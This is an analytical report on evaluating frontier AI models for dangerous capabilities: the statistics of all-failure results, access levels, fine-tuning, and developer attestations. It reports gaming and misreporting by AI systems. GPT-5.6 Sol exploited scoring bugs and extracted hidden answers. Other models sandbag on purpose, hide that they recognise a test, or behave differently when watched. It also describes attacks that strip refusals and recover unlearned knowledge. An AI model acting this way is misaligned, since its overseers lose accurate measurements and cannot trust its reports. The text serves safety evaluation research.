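Evaluators who have all this access will often find that a model simply fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails in every run, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. This is a good approximation for 30 runs or more. If the true rate were above the limit, the evaluators would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time.

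| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 10 tries succeeds at least once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

If a model fails every run, the test still can't exclude a success rate that would give an attacker making the same number of tries a 95% chance of at least one success. To lower that chance to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 runs for each try the attacker will make. For an attacker who tries ten times, that is nearly 600 runs, which is feasible with short questions but expensive with hours-long attacks on simulated networks.

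The bound applies only to the prompts and scaffold tried, because the formula assumes that the runs are a fair sample of whatever the claim is about. Running 300 different prompts once each supports a broader claim than running one prompt 300 times, but only about the average success rate over prompts of that kind. That average can be below 1% even if one prompt in 200 works every time. Attackers search for a prompt that works instead of choosing prompts at random, and once someone finds one, others can copy it.

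No statistical correction removes this limit, because nobody has a list of all possible prompts to sample from. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that sampling can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so results depend on the evaluator's techniques. Results also depend on the subject of the task. UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much a model could help in others.

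Evaluators can also overstate n. Suppose they run 30 tasks ten times each and the model fails all 300 runs. If each task is either within the model's reach or completely beyond it, the repeats add almost nothing, so the evaluators have only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. Refusals also inflate n. If 60 of 100 runs end in refusals, only 40 runs tested the ability, and the bound rises from 3% to 7%. Runs in which a tool crashed or time ran out need to be excluded too, and evaluators usually can't identify refusals, crashes or timeouts without reading the transcripts.

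### METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

Successes need checking too, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had a high level of access. Through an API, it could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own scaffold and written answers to a risk questionnaire.

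METR ran its usual suite of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

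METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs with cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

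Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated measures something different. Counting them as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without the forbidden shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do. Discarding them removes more evidence from some tasks than from others, and left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The cheating is also relevant to an evaluator concerned with hacking, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a scoring system is a small attack on a computer system.

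A list of passes and failures shows none of these distinctions. An automatic scorer would record a stolen answer as a pass, so evaluators need the full transcript of each run, including every command, file change and intermediate submission. The raw chain of thought can help show whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. Even then, any cheating the reviewers miss counts as success. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should keep those as well.

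METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI R&D, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which made a large leap beyond existing models unlikely. That judgement seems reasonable, but querying the model contributed little to it. An argument from the trend is also least reliable for models that depart from the trend, which are the ones evaluators most need to catch.

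Anthropic gave METR less time to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 than the European guidance on testing recommends. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

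Queries can provide evidence on the first question, because a model that fails at long research tasks is unlikely to transform a research company. They can't settle the second, which is about how Anthropic's staff had worked over the preceding months. METR also said that it hadn't tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic nevertheless described external testing as consistent with its own finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development, which is accurate but a weaker claim than independent confirmation.

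METR had another difficulty. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that querying alone can't support a rigorous audit. There are so many possible inputs that evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding unusual failures. Querying a complete system also prevents evaluators from studying its parts separately. The results depend on how evaluators write their prompts. A developer who knows the test could train the model to behave well on it without fixing the underlying flaw. When a language model is asked to explain a decision, its explanation often doesn't match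 how it reached that decision. Evaluators also learn little from a bad output about how to repair the model.

Some of these objections apply mainly to lower levels of access. An evaluator who can switch off the classifiers can at least roughly separate their effects from the model's. The raw chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, though also imperfect. When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside evaluators of leading models were publicly known to have little more than black-box access and documents such as model cards (short public descriptions of a model). METR had considerably more for GPT-5.6 Sol. The objection about repairs matters to developers but has little bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

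The objection about the number of inputs is much harder to answer. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is five words in a fixed order, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, and an evaluator sending a million queries a second would need about three million years to try them all. None of the rungs described so far shortens that search much.

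One argument for testing a model only by querying it, known as black-box access, is that an evaluator doesn't need more access than an attacker will have. If the developer will offer the model only through an API, a test through the API uses the same route as an attack would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports part of this argument. It describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also avoids some risks of deeper access. The paper doesn't claim that black-box access is always sufficient, and it leaves open when an audit needs more.

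Querying a model can be enough to show that a danger exists. If an evaluator gets a working exploit from the product through an ordinary account, a customer can get one too. Access to the weights would not strengthen that conclusion.

An evaluator with the same kind of access as an attacker still can't establish that a model lacks a capability or behavior, because the two don't have the same resources. An evaluation team might have two weeks, whereas thousands of customers can search for months and share what they find. An attacker may also know something the evaluator doesn't, such as the trigger for a backdoor. And the API may later offer fine-tuning, or someone may steal the weights, in which case the attacker is no longer limited to queries.

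Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits are more useful even for a system that people will only use as a black box, mainly because they are more efficient. Access to gradients lets evaluators search for weaknesses directly instead of guessing at prompts, and a model that withstands these stronger attacks is more likely to withstand weaker ones. This partly makes up for the evaluator's limited time. However, some white-box attacks change the model's internal states in ways that no API customer could, so their success doesn't show that the product is vulnerable.

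Higher levels of black-box access can provide some of the same margin. If a helpful-only model with no classifiers repeatedly fails a task that is much easier than the real attack, the protected product is unlikely to help an API customer carry out the attack. If the helpful-only model succeeds, the developer's case depends on the safeguards, and evaluators have to search for ways around them. Black-box access is weakest for this search because a single overlooked prompt can invalidate the result. If the weights are open, or the threat model includes their theft, evaluators need much more than query access to match what an attacker would have.

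### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is, because it may hide a dangerous ability or follow rules that it would otherwise break. It may also look less safe than it is if it complies with a harmful request because it has concluded that the scenario is fictional.

Running more tests doesn't correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. After 10,000 runs their estimate will be very precise, but it will still be a tenth of the rate in use.

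Evaluators can look for comments such as "this is probably a test" in the chain of thought, but a decrease in such comments is ambiguous. Transformer reports that Apollo Research found these comments far less often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The newer model might have been worse at recognising tests, or, as OpenAI cautioned in its system card, it might have recognised them without writing so. METR, which had the raw chain of thought, observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment in the same model. This makes it less likely that the model was simply unaware, although the two groups used different tests.

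Anthropic searched test transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of deliberate underperformance, according to the company's description quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or any consideration of these.

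Comparing snapshots is useful because a model that began to hide an ability late in training might do worse than its earlier versions. But the sample from each snapshot is small. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final model and none showed a sign of sandbagging, the true rate of visible signs could still be 1.2%. Checking transcripts would also miss sandbagging that left no trace in the text. In thezvi's account, Anthropic argues that a model that regularly sandbagged would probably mention it at least sometimes. thezvi doubts this will remain true of more capable models.

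Another approach is to make the test hard to distinguish from real use. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, a new model responds in conversations that users had with an earlier model. The company found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. At that rate, an evaluator with 300 independent tasks would have a 47% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

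Deployment simulation measures ordinary misbehaviour better than dangerous ability. Few employees ask for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power company, so the recordings contain little of what a misuse evaluator needs. Evaluators can write realistic requests themselves, but a task that demands rare and dangerous skills may look suspicious however well they write it. Keeping tasks private at least makes it harder to train a model to fail them on purpose, a possibility UK AISI has raised.

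METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it could be more worried if a future model showed much less visible misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, since doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

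## What fine-tuning, model internals and weights add

Evaluators with more than query access can read the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, or change the model and see whether its score rises. Each kind of access helps with a different claim.

| Access | What evaluators can do with it | Claim it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the chance of an answer instead of estimating it from many runs | How often a behaviour occurs |
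| Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data | Train away refusals and underperformance, and measure what an attacker's training would add | A capability is absent |
| Activations (the numbers inside the model while it processes an input) | Look for internal signs of deception, or switch off parts of the model | A low score reflects real weakness |
| Gradients | Search efficiently for inputs or internal changes that produce a chosen output | Safeguards hold |
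| The weights | All of the above, plus any retraining the evaluators can afford | A capability is absent even from a stolen or published copy |

### Token probabilities in place of repeated runs

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then uses these probabilities to draw one token, and an evaluator with black-box access sees only that token. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probabilities can estimate performance directly, which reduces the variance of the results.

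Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gives the right letter a probability p of 3%. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read this figure from one query. An evaluator who can only sample has to estimate it from repeated runs. The standard error of a rate estimated from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so getting the error down to half a percentage point takes about 1,160 runs.

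The saving on a whole test is smaller, because questions differ in difficulty. If p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and evaluators sample each of N questions K times, the variance of the average score is

[variance of p across questions + (average of p(1 − p)) / K] / N

The first term comes from the choice of test questions, and the second comes from randomness in the model's sampled answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 60% chance on the rest. The first term is then 0.04, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.20. With one sample per question, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. Ten samples per question reduce it to 2.4. Reading the model's answer probabilities directly removes the second term and reduces the standard error to 2.0 points with 100 queries. To match that with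 one sample per question, the evaluators would have to write 500 more questions.

Output probabilities are most valuable for measuring rare behaviour. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning a harmful answer, evaluators who can see its probabilities can find this with one query, while those who can only sample would need about 300,000 runs without a harmful answer to rule out a rate that high.

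Token probabilities are much less informative about long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens in a laboratory protocol a 95% probability, the chance of that exact text is about 1 in 28,500, but many other wordings would be just as correct. Similarly, when a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, which evaluators still have to sample. For an hours-long attack on a simulated network, token probabilities save very little sampling.

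### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Fine-tuning lets evaluators test whether a model lacks an ability without having to find the right prompt for it. To learn how well this works, researchers use models in which they have deliberately hidden abilities, so they know in advance what is hidden.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Most experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

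Training on a few good demonstrations was usually enough to recover hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example often recovered most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because its one-letter answers carry less information than full solutions. Demonstrations from one area of a subject usually unlocked the other areas too, even when each had its own password.

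The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Evaluators would have the same problem with any model that is better at a task than the experts who write the demonstrations.

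Evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, when they have someone who can recognise a good answer but nobody who can write good examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It recovered less in maths, where the locked model imitated a system so weak that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a model whose hidden ability was harder to recover. They used circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, and again let a password restore the ability. Prompting still recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. Only fine-tuning recovered it on code generation, so an evaluator with only query access would have reported that the model could not write the code.

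### Changing the model or changing the prompt

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They assembled 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in which eight unlearning methods had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology to varying degrees. They then ran eleven attacks on each version. Five searched for an input that would elicit the suppressed knowledge, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

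The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. The most successful unlearning method reduced the score to 26% with little harm to general ability. The best tampering attack raised it back to 66%, but the best input attack raised it only to 28%, so the results of input attacks alone would have looked reassuring. Only one method kept the score below 40% under every attack, and the model it produced struggled to write fluently.

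The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private input attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. These results support Casper and colleagues' argument that a model that withstands stronger attacks is more likely to withstand weaker ones. But the private attack did better than fine-tuning on the other five models, so fine-tuning isn't reliable enough to replace input attacks.

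Che and colleagues also found that a few kinds of weakness explained most of the differences in attack success. When they used tampering results to help predict how badly a model would do against the worst input attack, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, and all the models were derived from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

*TamperBench* (2026) puts many such attacks and defences into a common set of tests. It measures general ability as well as compliance with harmful requests, so evaluators can see whether an attack that removed a model's refusals also made it less capable. If they measured only compliance, they could mistake a damaged model for a harmless one.

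### Distinguishing sandbagging from weakness

Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, an evaluator doesn't know which models are hiding capabilities, and has to avoid mistaking a weak model for one that underperforms on purpose, or "sandbags". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can tell the two apart. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

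The red team made the task hard. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated the mistakes of an 8-billion-parameter one. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed at full ability. The red team also gave two of the benign models odd behaviors as decoys, such as using many double negatives.

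In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and inspect activations, but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and said it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. One of the wrongly flagged models was a copy of the small Llama with non-functional layers added to make it look bigger. The team had expected a large model to be capable, so it mistook ordinary weakness for pretence.

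Activations gave a better signal, but the team mostly ignored it. The team had built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, by having each model play honest and dishonest characters and learning which patterns separated the two. The probes gave Cedar elevated deception scores across many tests, but they also reacted to the decoys' double negatives and failed altogether on Oak. The team had no reliable way to tell true alarms from false ones.

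In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained models on a single correct demonstration from a test and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it with 96% confidence. The team also cleared one benign model but became less sure of Oak, so it finished with two of five correct. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the team ran out of time before training on that test.

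Training on a single demonstration removed the underperformance of both sandbaggers, but it was a poor detector because it sometimes improved benign models too. For a misuse evaluator, removing underperformance is usually more important than detecting sandbagging, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can investigate later whether it was sandbagging. The demonstration has to come from the right test, however. Training on other tasks worked against Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but would have missed Oak. Training the models to stop refusing did not remove the underperformance of either.

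Taylor and colleagues took the idea of a blind contest from Marks and colleagues (2025), whose *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* had four teams search one model for a goal that researchers had trained into it. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the three successful teams could also search the data.

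Researchers have since tried to recover hidden performance without any training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They asked four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the same 400 questions with a prompt to answer correctly and with one that encouraged wrong answers, and recorded which heads tended to be active together. When the prompt encouraged wrong answers, groups of heads that normally worked together became less connected in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. The smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, while rewording the prompt to answer correctly moved the measure by at most 0.24.

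The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. In every combination, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average, though the size of the recovery varied between models. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. Niyigaba and colleagues could compare honest and dishonest answers from the same model because they controlled the prompts. The method may be hardest to use where evaluators most need it, because an evaluator who suspects that a model underperforms under every prompt has no honest answers for comparison.

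### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning to inform a release decision in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, some specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as they thought this attacker would, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

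They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they added training with a web browser and specialist data, including protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition hacking challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

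The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one and lower on the other three.

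In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

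Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

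This is far better evidence of absence than a test of the released model, but the attempt could have fallen short of the worst case. The training datasets were fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also did no malicious fine-tuning on the other open models it used for comparison, so it probably underestimated both those models and what attackers could already do. The finding provides little evidence about later open models, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together reach a dangerous level.

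OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning study instead of repeating it, because the fine-tuning took so many resources. METR (2025) received a draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model, o4-mini. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR counted eight.

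One of METR's requests was for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI largely met it by publishing results for a version with only its refusals removed. METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't disclose them. The missing thresholds matter because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests METR considered, all except protocol errors. Without them, an outsider could check how OpenAI drew out the model's abilities but not whether the results justified the conclusion.

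### Teaching a skill or revealing one

If a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have had the skill all along or may have learned it from the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the answer. If a model can translate French with a dictionary in the prompt, that doesn't show it already knew French, and enough training examples can supply the knowledge just as the dictionary does.

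Both effects appear in the sandbagging contest. One demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same replies and the models could copy the winning moves. Oak gained 35 points on hacking, but its password unlocked only 13, so an evaluator who took the whole gain as a measure of sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

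Evaluators can use several controls to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model new knowledge or recovered knowledge that had survived unlearning. One is to train the model too briefly to teach it much. Che and colleagues found that a single training step raised hazardous-biology scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. A model is unlikely to learn that much biology in one step, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. Another control is to fine-tune on text that contains little of the tested biology, as Che and colleagues did with general encyclopaedia text. A rise in the score after that training would be stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived.

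Another control is to give the same training to a comparable model with no hidden capabilities. In the contest, the trusted reference model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks from a single demonstration. If a suspect model gained 30 points on the same tasks, about 20 would need another explanation. The comparison works only if both models learn at the same rate, and a larger model may learn faster.

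Evaluators should keep the final test separate from the training examples, as OpenAI did with its professional hacking challenges. They should also test a version trained to stop refusing but not taught anything about the subject. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing rather than from specialist training. Switching off attention heads almost entirely avoids the problem of teaching the model the subject, since it gives the model no new information.

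How much the distinction matters depends on the threat model. It is central when evaluators want to know whether a model is deceiving its testers, or what customers could get from a product they can't fine-tune. If the weights are public, an attacker can teach the model too, so a taught skill counts as part of the risk if the attacker could do the same training as the evaluators. Wallace and colleagues noted that some of their datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, so their biology result is closer to an upper bound on what novices could do than to a forecast.

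### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and researchers had locked the abilities artificially. A password lock is a simple rule added late in training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a deeper lock by training very small models with a password from the start, and these models took two to four times as much data to unlock. A large model that had learned on its own to underperform strategically might take far more data, or might avoid the successes that reinforcement learning needs to reward.

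Some differences could make the evaluator's job easier. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about its strategy may reveal it in writing, whereas their sandbaggers were trained directly and had no need to write out a strategy. The published experiments don't show which effect would be larger in a leading model. Their success at unlocking abilities is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning is worth doing, but weaker evidence that a model that still fails afterwards lacks the ability.

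Researchers could settle much of this by running the same experiments on leading closed models, but outsiders seldom get the access to do so. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators were often restricted to querying models, and METR still worked through an API later that year.

### Developers' objections and tools on their servers

Developers have commercial and security reasons for refusing this access. Even token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. A model produces its logits by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed table. If that list has 8,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 logits can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects a little more than 8,000 complete sets of logits can work out the list's length, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues add that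 activations and gradients could help an outsider reconstruct some of the model's parameters, and in the extreme case the weights themselves.

Evaluators can also create dangerous material. An attacker could use a dataset that reliably removes a model's refusals, or a list of the gaps in its classifiers. People who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. These are reasonable concerns for a closed model, but they don't apply to published weights, which anyone can already study.

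These objections apply more strongly to handing over a copy of the weights than to allowing the tests. Charnock and colleagues favour structured access, in which evaluators use grey-box and white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator could submit a fine-tuning dataset and a set of test questions and get back scores and transcripts, or send a probe and get back its readings. The developer could limit how many probabilities each query returns and log every request. Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices.

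This arrangement protects the weights but makes the evaluators more dependent on the developer. They can use only the tools the interface offers, and they have to trust that it is running the right checkpoint. The developer may also be able to see the test questions and could later train on them, deliberately or by accident. Secure enclaves (sealed computing environments) might eventually keep each side's secrets from the other, but they are still cumbersome for large models.

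If a developer will grant only one of these kinds of access, evaluators who need to show that a capability is absent should usually ask for fine-tuning. In several of the experiments, fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities that prompting missed, and it can run on the developer's servers. Probes are less reliable on current evidence, and token probabilities are useful for a narrower question. Fine-tuning also requires good demonstrations of the dangerous task or something close to it, and for a biological threat these may be harder to get than the access.

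## Documents, interviews and work inside the developer

Although querying shows what a model does and fine-tuning shows what someone could make it do, evaluators have to learn from the developer what it trained the model on, what its own tests found, and how the model has behaved while the developer's staff were using it. They can do this by reading documents, questioning staff or working in the developer's offices, and they then have to decide how far to trust what they learn.

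### What model information adds

Charnock and colleagues sort non-public facts about a model into four types and describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. The table gives one example of each.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites the developer left out | An estimate of how much dual-use data got past the filters | Controlled searches of the datasets |
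| Deployment settings | The system prompt | Sampling settings | The design of the agent scaffold |
| Internal tests | Yes-or-no statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of the protections in place | The thresholds at which filters act | The classifiers themselves, for direct testing |

Suppose a developer tells evaluators only that it filtered documents about dangerous pathogens out of the training data. The evaluators might expect the model to be weak in this area. If the developer adds that the raw data contained a million such documents and the filter caught 99% of them, the evaluators know that about 10,000 got through. With permission to search the data, they can check whether any of those documents describes the step they are worried about. If one does and the model still fails at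 that step, they have a reason to try harder to draw the knowledge out before reporting that the model lacks it.

Internal results help evaluators check their own work. If an outside team measures a score of 20% on a hacking test and then learns that the developer's team got 60% with a better scaffold, it knows that its own figure is too low. More runs with the weaker scaffold would have reduced the statistical uncertainty without correcting the underestimate. Full reports can also correct a misleading impression given by the developer. Charnock and colleagues mention cases in which developers reported results only with safeguards applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who bypassed them.

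Information doesn't replace access to the model. In Charnock and colleagues' example, an evaluator who can only send queries would find a backdoor very hard to detect even with the full dataset. Documents are also of little use to a team without time to read them. The most useful disclosures would also do the most damage if they leaked, so a company that worries mainly about trade secrets could offer deeper access to the model and fewer documents.

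### METR's first review of a risk report

Anthropic writes risk reports that set out, claim by claim, its argument for how much risk its models pose. The first one METR formally reviewed covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It did not cover misuse, such as a novice using a model to work on a biological weapon, but an evaluator of misuse would need the same kinds of evidence.

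For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, and sample data from its alignment tests, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It also shared the internal evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. A small METR team worked on this material from 20 August to late October 2025 and could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel.

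METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in writing to hide a bad motive, because training could make the concealment automatic. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out the possibility that Opus 4 recognised tests without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

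The review also changed the risk report itself. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by revising its report or answering questions. The final documents therefore present a stronger argument than the one METR first received.

### Attestation

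Some of what METR needed to know it had no way of checking. It asked Anthropic for attestations, which are formal statements by a developer that a particular fact is true. METR drew up an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and for each one Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. The assumptions included the following:

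- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability covered by its safety thresholds.
- Nobody had observed the model underperforming on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic's monitoring would have been expected to catch it.
- METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive or otherwise misaligned reasoning.

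METR couldn't publish the answers. Each "yes" would help with a problem that is hard to address by querying the model, such as sandbagging or weak elicitation. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI gave METR a simpler attestation, confirming that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

A developer's attestation can be wrong even when it is sincere. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error mattered because METR and Anthropic were both using the model's written reasoning as evidence, and such pressure makes that reasoning less reliable. Evaluators should probably ask how the developer knows that an attestation is true whenever their conclusion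 depends on it.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with what individual employees believed, so it asked to interview people who hadn't seen the company's responses. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of the review, METR had done only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

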